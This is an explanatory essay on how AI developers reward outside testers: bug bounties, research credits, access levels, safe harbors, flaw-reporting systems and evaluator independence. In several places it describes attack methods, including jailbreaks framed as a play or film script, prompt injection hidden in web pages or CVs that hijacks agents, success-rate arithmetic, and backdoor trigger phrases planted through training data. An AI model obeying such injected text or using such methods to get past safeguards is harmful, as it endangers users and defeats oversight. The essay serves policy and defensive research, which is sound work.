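OpenAI said in 2023 that model safety problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". An engineer can reproduce the account-number flaw in a minute, add the missing check and confirm that the flaw is gone. But if a tester gets a model to give dangerous instructions by presenting the request as a scene in a play, blocking that wording leaves many others, and the developer may need months of research to find a broader defence.

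Google excluded jailbreaks from its AI bounty for similar reasons. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, explain that a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who uses it, which makes the harm to other users hard to assess. Triage staff also struggle to apply the rule on duplicate reports. If one tester frames a jailbreak as a play and another frames it as a film script, it isn't clear whether the second has found something new.

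In March 2026 OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty to cover some problems its security bounty had left out. The program accepts reports of prompt injection, of ways to make OpenAI's models reveal proprietary information about their reasoning, and of ways to evade account bans and controls on automated use. Testers can earn up to $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible problem if they include clear steps to address it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI will not pay for "general product improvements", according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. In effect, the program accepts the model flaws that most resemble ordinary software bugs.

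Companies differ on which prompt injection attacks qualify for a reward. GitHub, which hosts software projects, generally treats prompt injection as the user's responsibility if the user chose to give the AI tool the material containing the hidden instructions. That would include a recruiter who asks a model to read a CV with hidden instructions in it. OpenAI could reward the same attack if it reliably made the recruiter's agent do something harmful.

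So far OpenAI's safety bounty has paid little. Quinn found two rewards averaging $500 within days of the launch. A few months later, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted six rewards and a three-month average of $250, the programme's minimum. According to the post, the likeliest explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust, but too few people may know about the bounty, or OpenAI may be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. OpenAI does not publish which reports it rejects or why, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

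### Should an attack have to work half the time?

OpenAI's announcement requires prompt injections to have a 50% success rate. The forum post calls this "far too high of a burden" because an attack can do serious damage even if it works only once. It gives the example of a terrorist group that needs a single successful jailbreak to get help with a weapon.

That example is a good argument against a threshold for jailbreaks, but OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks. Someone attacking a model through their own account can keep trying. If a jailbreak works 1% of the time, 299 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. An attacker who hides instructions on a web page may get only one attempt at each visitor's agent, so the success rate matters more. But if 10,000 agents read the page, an attack that works 1% of the time would still hijack about 100 of them.

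Triage staff have a reason to want a threshold, however. Brown and Jaycox explain that when an attack fails on the first attempt, staff can't know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works only about once in a hundred times. Small differences between models, or a later change in training, can also make a problem disappear and return. For a 95% chance of seeing an attack that works half the time, staff need five attempts, which cost $50 if each is a $10 agent run. For an attack that works 1% of the time, they need the same 299 attempts as the jailbreaker, which cost $2,990.

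Some threshold is therefore reasonable, but 50% is a poor choice. It doesn't account for how many people an attack could reach or how badly it could hurt them. It is also hard to apply near the boundary, since OpenAI's announcement does not specify how many attempts a tester must make. In a 20-run test, an attack with a true success rate of 50% would succeed fewer than ten times 41% of the time.

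The programme's rules, as the forum post quotes them, are more flexible than the announcement. OpenAI will consider an attack that works some of the time if its impact is high and the tester can show that it was not "a one-off fluke". A tester whose attack works 20% of the time may not know which standard applies.

OpenAI could instead ask for enough runs to estimate the success rate, then base the reward on that rate, the number of people exposed and the harm to each. But a tester would need about 500 runs to see five successes from an attack that works 1% of the time. At $10 a run, that would cost $5,000, or 20 times the safety bounty's recent average payment. OpenAI could supply credits for those runs once a tester had shown one convincing success, which would cost much less than giving every tester 500 free runs at the start.

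### Google's AI bounty and Mozilla's 0DIN

Google began paying for flaws in its generative AI products in October 2023. By December 2024 it had received more than 140 reports and paid over $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to reduce the problem, a rate similar to that of Google's other bounties. At least for the types of flaw Google accepted, reports about AI were no less useful than reports about ordinary software.

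The sums were small for Google, which says it paid more than $17 million to over 700 researchers across all its programmes in 2025. According to the forum post, the AI bounty now offers up to $20,000 for the most serious flaws in its most important products. Google gives top priority to attacks that make its AI take harmful actions or leak sensitive data. It also pays for attacks that steal a model's complete parameters, but not for jailbreaks or hallucinations.

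Testers repeatedly asked Google to include jailbreaks in its bug bounty. Brown and Jaycox wrote that Google would instead offer grants to particular researchers, partly to learn how to judge the impact of jailbreaks and recognise duplicates. The grants would pay in advance for research into flaws that the bounty could not price.

Google also lets testers publish once it has had reasonable time to fix a problem, a policy it sums up as "we buy bugs, not silence". OpenAI and Anthropic impose much stricter secrecy in their private jailbreak bounties.

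Mozilla runs a bounty called 0DIN for flaws in other companies' models. 0DIN pays between $500 and $15,000 and covers widely used models from developers including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. It generally pays up to $5,000 for jailbreaks, which must be new and work on the latest generation of models. The top payments are for flaws that, for example, expose enough of a closed model for someone to copy it.

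0DIN addresses two of the problems that make model flaws hard to reward. Testers can send a short summary before writing a full report, and within three business days 0DIN tells them whether the flaw is in scope and roughly what it might pay. Triage staff spend less time on a summary than on a full report, and testers avoid writing full reports that 0DIN would reject.

It also shares rewards when several people find the same flaw. If two testers submit equally good reports of a $2,500 flaw within a week of each other, each gets $1,250. For a low-severity flaw, the first tester gets the full reward, the second gets half and the third gets 20%. Sharing makes a tester's income depend less on luck, though splitting a fixed sum does not increase the average payment.

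Because 0DIN doesn't own the models, it can't promise testers that the developers will tolerate the testing or fix the flaws they find. It tries to notify the developer, which can choose to receive the full details. Its terms also don't promise free model use, so testers may have to buy tokens from the company whose model they are attacking and risk losing their accounts.

### AI-written reports strain the bounties

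AI has made vulnerability reports much easier to write, but someone still has to check each one. HackerOne's submissions rose 76% in the year to March 2026 while the valid share stayed at 25%, according to *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop*, a Financial Times report. For every 100 reports the platform used to receive, it now receives 176, and the number of valid ones has risen from 25 to 44. Its customers learn about 19 more real flaws but must reject 57 more invalid reports.

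Submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false positives or poor AI-generated findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Ross McKerchar, head of information security at the security company Sophos, said the bad reports came from beginners and from experienced researchers whom AI agents had misled. He said skilled AI developers who automate both searching for bugs and reporting them were causing "absolute carnage".

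Sophos notes that its own bounty had a low ratio of valid to invalid reports even before AI made the problem worse.

In March, Google asked for stronger proof in its bounty for open-source software and stopped paying for some minor flaws. In *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, Keverenge (2026) describes reports with invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw, and others about real coding mistakes in parts of a program that never run. The new rules were not enough, and on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in that programme, saying that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid.

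The pause does not affect Google's other bounties, and the open-source programme still accepts reports about flaws in the supply chain, the process of building and distributing software. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) adds that Google is directing testers to a separate scheme that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. Google has promised an update on the paused reports in the first quarter of 2027.

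GitHub kept its bounty open but made it more selective. In May it began requiring a working demonstration of the harm, and replaced cash with company merchandise for findings that lead to a fix but pose no significant risk. It accepts AI-assisted reports as long as the tester has checked them. From 27 July, GitHub (2026) divided its rewards into two levels.

| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
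|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub pays beginners less so that it can spend more on testers who have already proved useful. A tester can qualify for the higher rates with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Newcomers with no record on HackerOne can submit up to four reports while they establish one. This limit quickly stops someone who sends hundreds of automated reports but still gives a careful beginner a chance.

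The clearest evidence about incentives comes from curl, the data transfer tool. In *Death by a thousand slops* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), Daniel Stenberg reported that about 20% of that year's submissions were AI slop and only about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. Curl stopped paying bounties in January 2026. The number of reports then rose, but by April, Stenberg said, slop was no longer a problem, and the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had passed its 2024 level, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*.

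This suggests but does not prove that the cash had attracted many of the bad reports. Curl also changed how people could submit reports during the same period, and AI models were getting better at finding real flaws. Curl is unusually well known, so people may report flaws to it for the recognition. A less famous project that stopped paying might hear from fewer testers.

Better reports still take time to handle. In a later post on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg gave the results for 45 AI-generated reports, apparently the batch from Anthropic's scanner that he had been working through earlier. Curl's maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities. Another 36 described ordinary bugs, three described no bug, and one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

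Duplicate reports are also increasing. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained that different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. A developer could add to this problem by giving thousands of testers credits for the same model.

A flood of reports can also drive away the testers programmes most want to keep. Shubham Shah, an experienced security researcher, said that slow reviews had made him reluctant to keep reporting to some programmes he had contributed to for a decade. Help Net Security expects some researchers like him to move to private work and invitation-only bounties.

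### Matching the payment to the flaw

The table compares a research credit, a cash bounty and a bounty that includes free access, such as Anthropic's.

| | Credits alone | Cash bounty alone | Cash bounty with free access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer pays for | Model use, whatever it produces | An accepted report | Model use and an accepted report |
| When it pays | Before the search | After triage | Access before, cash after |
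| Who bears the cost of failure | Developer loses the cost of the tokens; tester loses time | Tester loses time and the cost of any tokens | Developer loses the cost of the tokens; tester loses time |
| Who takes part | People with an approved proposal | Often anyone who accepts the rules; increasingly people with a track record | Usually accepted applicants |
| Triage load | Many applications, probably few reports | Many reports, most of them invalid | Manageable with vetting; potentially very heavy without it |
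| Duty to report | None stated in the main research programmes | Testers must report what they find under rules like OpenAI's | Depends on the terms; the developer may also keep data from failed attempts |

Credits alone give people little reason to submit worthless reports, because reports earn no prize. A cash bounty encourages such reports, but testers who buy their own tokens still risk some money on each search. Combining free tokens with an open cash bounty removes that small deterrent, which is why the participation model in the previous section produced so many automated testers.

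Cash is a good reward for finding flaws in a developer's own websites and servers. Staff can usually reproduce such a flaw easily and tell whether a fix works, and the tester may need few or no tokens. Hacktron's bill shows that tokens can be a large expense even for this kind of testing, but a higher bounty can cover it without the developer having to choose which model the tester uses.

A mixture of cash and credits suits prompt injection better. The developer can pay cash for a new attack that causes clear harm, and give the tester credits to measure how often it works. A tester who reports a dangerous attack that rarely succeeds then doesn't have to spend more than the bounty to prove it.

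Universal jailbreaks suit a bounty with free access because the developer can define success in advance, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their fixed sets of questions. Triage staff can check whether a jailbreak passes the test without first deciding whether it duplicates another, for example when one uses a film script and the other a play. They still have to settle duplicates before paying. The developer may also pay for jailbreaks that work on the subjects in the fixed set but fail on others.

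A bounty works poorly for research that may not find a flaw. Suppose a tester wants to know whether 50 known jailbreaks share a common cause, or how often a new safeguard fails in ten languages. The answer could help the developer even if the safeguard never fails, but a conventional bounty would pay nothing. Credits can cover the tokens, and the developer could ask for a short report of the results in return, much as Google does with its research grants.

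When testers use a model to find flaws in somebody else's software, the AI developer pays for the tokens, but the software's maintainers have to triage the reports. The developer therefore has less reason to worry about how many bad reports its credits lead to. It can correct this by giving credits to the maintainers or by requiring other recipients to check their findings before reporting them.

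In a pilot with six open-source projects, GitHub and Microsoft checked thousands of raw AI findings and reduced them to 99 private reports (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). That still averages more than 16 reports per project, but a maintainer can read that many.

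## What do credits fail to reach?

Credits pay for model use, but some obstacles to testing have little to do with cost. Credit holders usually cannot inspect the model's internals, and they can lose their accounts for attacking it. They may have nobody to report findings to, and they need the goodwill of the company whose product they are testing for flaws.

### Testing from the outside

Research credits usually buy the same access that any paying customer has, which lets the tester send prompts and read the answers. Auditors call this black-box access. With grey-box access, the tester also gets some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next token. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers learned in training) and its activations (the values computed while processing a prompt). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for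 Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also describes outside-the-box access, which covers information such as the training data, the source code and the results of the developer's own tests.

Some flaws are very hard to find with prompts alone. Suppose someone has planted a backdoor by tampering with the training data, so that the model drops its safeguards whenever a prompt contains a certain three-word phrase. A vocabulary of 20,000 words gives eight trillion possible phrases. At the prices used earlier, $1,000 buys about 36,000 prompts on Fable 5.2, so a tester who tried one random phrase per prompt would have about a one-in-220-million chance of hitting the right one. A real tester would guess more cleverly, but Casper and colleagues conclude from earlier research that black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors and other failures that typical tests miss.

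White-box access makes the search more efficient. An attack program can use gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would alter the output, to calculate which words to change next instead of guessing. A tester can also alter the model's activations directly to learn whether it could produce a dangerous answer, before anyone has found a prompt that elicits one.

Prompts alone can also leave a tester unsure what a result means. If a model doesn't explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, it may lack the knowledge, it may have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. The developer has nothing to fix if the model lacks the knowledge, but if only the filter stopped it, anyone who gets past the filter could extract everything the model has learned. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock,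 Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to distinguish these cases. The developer can give evaluators a "helpful-only" version, which isn't trained to refuse, or let them switch the filters off. Reading the model's reasoning can also help, since it may show that the model has the knowledge before it refuses.

Deeper access can even save tokens. A tester who can only sample answers needs the 299 attempts calculated earlier to catch an attack that works 1% of the time. With token probabilities, the tester could sometimes estimate that rate from a single attempt, for example when the attack's success depends on whether the answer begins with "Sure" or "Sorry". This would rarely work for an agent that takes 20 steps, because too many sequences could lead to the same harm.

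The table draws on the techniques that both groups of researchers list.

| Access | What it lets a tester do | Does a research credit buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Write attacks by hand, automate them, or try attacks developed on another model | Yes |
| Token probabilities | Estimate how likely a rare answer is | Sometimes, in part |
| Fine-tuning | Bring out abilities that safety training has hidden | OpenAI's did in 2023; Anthropic's do not |
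| A version without safeguards | Measure what the model could do if the safeguards failed | Not normally |
| Weights, activations and gradients | Calculate attacks and study the model's internal workings | Not normally |
| Training data, code and internal test results | Trace a flaw to its cause and choose better tests | Not normally |

Testers who do get deeper access often have little time to use it. The UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Credit holders have far more time, but only after a model is released.

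There is still a good argument for ordinary access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and gives results that match how the system behaves in practice. Most criminals also have only prompts, so they could use a jailbreak that a credit holder finds through the public API, whereas a flaw that appears only when someone edits the activations may never hurt anybody. But a failed search is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because it shows only that one tester with one budget found nothing. A developer deciding whether its safeguards are strong enough would also want to know how the model would behave without them.

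Deeper access also creates risks for the developer. Token probabilities can help a rival work out a model's size and design, and an outsider could misuse a version without safeguards. Even an honest tester can lose control of its access. METR (2026), the non-profit whose key was stolen in March, separates its keys for public models from its keys for hidden reasoning, unreleased models and models without production safeguards. The stolen key gave access only to public models. If it had given access to a model without safeguards, the thieves could have used that model for three weeks.

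In May, a second group probed METR's systems, possibly looking for access to frontier models. An independent researcher then found a bug in METR's public transcript viewer that exposed unpublished data, including some output from sensitive models. METR paid the researcher a bounty and found no sign that the attackers had obtained the data.

A developer can reduce these risks by keeping the model on its own servers and letting testers run white-box tools on it through an API. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, because the tester can do almost everything except copy the weights. Developers could offer it to a few credit holders with suitable projects, although building and supervising such a system would take more staff time than handing out tokens.

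### Permission to attack

A tester with a large credit can still lose an account or face a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise to protect good-faith testers from both.

With a legal safe harbor, a developer would agree not to sue researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, America's main anti-hacking law, or under the part of US copyright law that bans bypassing technical protections. With a technical safe harbor, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal and reinstate anyone it had suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would stay within the published scope, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

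Neither promise would stop a prosecutor from charging a tester. Generating certain images is a crime in some countries whatever the purpose, so the researchers also wanted governments to give clear guidance on testing for illegal content.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" examined the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their rules, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process. The safe harbors that existed mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts, and left out jailbreaks. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the sole right to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith, so a tester planning to publish an embarrassing result had little assurance of protection. After reading an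 early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety.

The team knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. They describe one case, in which an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Without refunds, such suspensions can soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars.

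Researchers told the team that they sometimes chose milder tests to avoid trouble. Many worked on Meta's Llama 2 because they could download it and test it without risking an account. These reports come from informal conversations with people who had decided to do the research anyway, so they can't show how common the problem was, and they leave out anyone who had been deterred entirely.

Two years later, testers have more legal protection, but their accounts are not much better protected. HackerOne's standard safe harbor does not mention account bans, and OpenAI and Anthropic still apply their ordinary usage rules to credit recipients.

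An Anthropic employee can seek an exemption for a close collaborator, but this helps only people who already know someone at the company. Longpre and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2024, writing that researchers had a strong impression that contacts at OpenAI helped applicants get into its programmes.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, goes further. Companies that sign it agree not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. Technical retaliation would presumably include suspending an account. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the model, misuse confidential data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by no more than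 30 business days except in exceptional cases. That is about six weeks, roughly half the 90 days that OpenAI's bug bounty aims for. But the promise seems to cover only evaluators the company has accepted, so a stranger with a paid account may get no protection.

Developers can reasonably worry that an attacker would pose as a researcher to take advantage of a safe harbor. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on what people do, and that anyone who breaks the rules loses it. This works well for lawsuits, because a court looks at the evidence afterwards, but less well for suspensions, because a developer can't safely wait to see what a user does with instructions for a weapon.

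For dangerous subjects, approving tests in advance is safer, and credit programmes already collect most of the information needed to do so. The company knows the applicant's name, institution and plan before it grants anything. It could exempt the planned tests from its usual enforcement with little extra work, as long as it also gave the tester a quick way to ask about unplanned ones.

### Where does a report go?

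A credit holder who finds a flaw may have trouble getting the developer to accept a report of it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, compared seven developers in July 2025. DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had no bounty for universal jailbreaks, and Meta's bounties accepted only privacy and security problems. A company without a bounty may still read an emailed report, but the tester has no published rules to rely on.

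Flaws that affect several companies' models are harder to test and report. A tester with Anthropic credits who finds a jailbreak on Fable 5.2 may suspect that it works on other companies' models too, but Anthropic's credits can't pay for tests on those models. Running the jailbreak five times on each of 20 questions would cost only $2.80 on GPT-6.2 Astra, but repeating an agent attack 20 times would cost $200 for each extra model. If the attack works on all of them, the tester has to fill in a separate form for each company.

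In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a shared system for reporting flaws in AI systems and compared 12 existing schemes run by AI developers, security agencies and groups that keep databases of AI incidents. The forms ranged from seven fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd page to 53 at MITRE, an American research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems. Only three schemes accepted anonymous reports. The team found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect their systems too. Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, let alone which one suited a particular flaw.

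FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system directs the person to the proper authorities and takes no report, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory, but a tester can fill in up to 30.

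The system then produces a report in a format that other organisations' software can read. It suggests which developers, security agencies and databases should receive a copy, based on the models the tester names. The tester can choose among them, or download the report and send it privately. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, so a hacker who broke into it would not find an archive of unrepaired flaws.

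The FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of the security researchers used a prototype of the form to report real flaws they had found earlier. They ran into ambiguous terms and questions with no "unknown" option, which the team then fixed. The sessions show that people could use the form, but the team has not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, quicker triage or faster repairs.

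The researchers who told Anthropic and xAI about invented resource names could have used FLARE-AI to send both companies the same report at once. But a better reporting form would not have brought the flaw within either company's scope, and someone at each company would still have had to accept responsibility for it.

Easier reporting can also waste developers' time. A worthless report sent to ten developers occupies ten triage teams instead of one, and bounty programs already struggle with AI-written submissions. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the system unless it controls who can send reports. Recipients of research credits would be a sensible group to admit first, because a developer has already checked who they are. The developer could also name a contact for reports in the email that awards the credits, which would take almost no effort.

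### Depending on the company under test

Developers choose who receives credits and can take them back. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes the broader point that outside access to the leading systems "remains dependent on developer discretion". A tester who wants another grant next year therefore has a reason not to upset the company. Even without hiding a finding, the tester could choose a safer topic, delay a paper or soften its title, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

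METR says on its website that it takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. But it does use "significant free tokens" from developers for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so losing them would affect much more than its tests of one company's model.

In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR founder Elizabeth Barnes listed this free access among METR's conflicting incentives, along with donations from individual employees of AI companies, which METR accepted at the time within limits. She thus treated the tokens as the same general kind of conflict as money. METR has since banned those donations but still accepts the tokens.

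Prices help explain that choice. At list price, 10,000 of the agent runs priced earlier would cost $100,000 on Fable 5.2. An evaluator that refused free tokens would have to raise that sum from donors for each large study, or run fewer tests and be less sure of the results.

METR's policy is to avoid conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports on companies. For example, METR told readers that it had shown its account of the 2026 security incidents to several AI companies before publication and made what it called minor wording changes in response. This kind of review lets companies catch mistakes or confidential details, but readers can't judge how minor the changes were without seeing the original. METR also avoids overstating its work. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it explains that it has not meant to claim to audit anyone or to provide meaningful oversight.

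Charging testers like any other customer would not make them independent, because a company can close a paying customer's account as easily as a credit holder's. It would also leave the testing to people with money, such as large security firms that may hope to sell their services to the same developers. A student who paid $1,000 to look for a flaw would have no grant to lose, but most students would never start at that price. Free access on fixed, published terms seems a smaller threat to honest testing than either high prices or favours that the developer can withdraw at any time.

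Disclosure helps readers allow for whatever conflict remains. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, makes maximum transparency the default for evaluators so that others can judge the quality and limits of their work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union, has also published best practice for third-party evaluators. A separate standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for external evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the property in question. Readers of a study that used credits would want to know how much credit the developer gave, whether it had approved the topic, what access it allowed and whether it saw the results first.

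### What the EU Code requires

After a model goes on sale, signatories to the European Code of Practice must give "adequate free access" to "an adequate number of independent external evaluators". This covers the most capable version on the market, its reasoning if available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators would therefore get access that a research credit normally doesn't buy.

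The Code also allows companies to use the test results only to assess and reduce serious risks, and it bars them from training models on an evaluator's prompts or the answers without permission. Anthropic's bounty terms, by contrast, let the company keep and use everything participants submit.

Signatories must normally also bring in outside evaluators before release. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests and requires a computing budget that allows long runs and repeats. Evaluators should be able to see activations and gradients where appropriate. A company can go ahead without outside evaluators if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds no one qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty.

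The Code does not define how many evaluators or how much access is adequate, so companies have a lot of discretion. A developer might argue that $1,000 in credits is enough, while an evaluator testing agents on Fable 5.2 would point out that it buys only 100 runs. The company also chooses the evaluators, although it must publish suitable criteria for assessing applications.

The duty is narrow in other ways. It concerns what the Code calls systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. A tester studying how hidden text in a CV misleads a recruiter's AI assistant might not qualify. Companies can also skip the free access for a model they judge to be about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. The European Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

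Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary. A company can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, including by requesting access to them. This power does not entitle universities or bug hunters to examine the models.

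### Who else could hand out access?

In their safe harbor proposal, Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities, public bodies or non-profits should decide which researchers get access. They saw the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), an American public programme, as a good place to try this because it already passes developers' credits on to researchers. Each partner institution would have its own keys, admit its own researchers and answer for any misuse. A developer could trace abuse to an institution without judging every proposal itself.

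This would help a researcher who had previously criticised a developer, since someone other than the developer would read the next application. The University of Michigan has already acted as the intermediary for social media studies using Meta's data. But Longpre and colleagues warn that companies could work with only a few partners or leave out critical ones. A university that has to answer for misuse might also turn down the riskiest jailbreak projects, and its approval can be slow, as Lavinda's team found.

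Developers would also still decide how many credits to give. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that they pay cash into a common fund instead, because philanthropy is too small and unpredictable to support the work. With cash, testers could choose whichever model most needed testing and pay for their own time, which credits don't cover.

A fund would cost each company more than credits would, but the difference may be smaller than it seems. If a tester spends $1,000 from the fund on OpenAI's models, OpenAI gets the money back as revenue and pays only to serve the requests, about $300 at a 70% margin. If the tester spends it on a rival's models, OpenAI gets back none of the part it contributed. Companies that expect to attract little testing therefore have less reason to join.

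Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, would start the fund. Testers would then depend less on any single company, but they would still depend on the industry. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves its members room to decide against them. An independent board could choose the projects, provided the companies had committed their money for several years and could not withdraw it after a bad result.

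Public money avoids that problem. METR already receives funding from the UK's AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office. But governments have their own priorities and may favour work on national security over, say, work on flaws that leak customers' messages. A cash grant also buys only black-box access at list price, and the recipient must accept the developer's usage rules and can still lose the account.

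Only the developer can lift those restrictions, but a law could require it to. The law could make each large developer admit testers approved by an independent body, protect their accounts and give reasons for any suspension. Legislators would have to decide who qualifies and how to prevent the theft of model versions that lack safeguards, and small developers might need help with the cost. The law would also have to set a minimum amount of free use, because otherwise a company could comply by admitting testers who couldn't afford the tokens.
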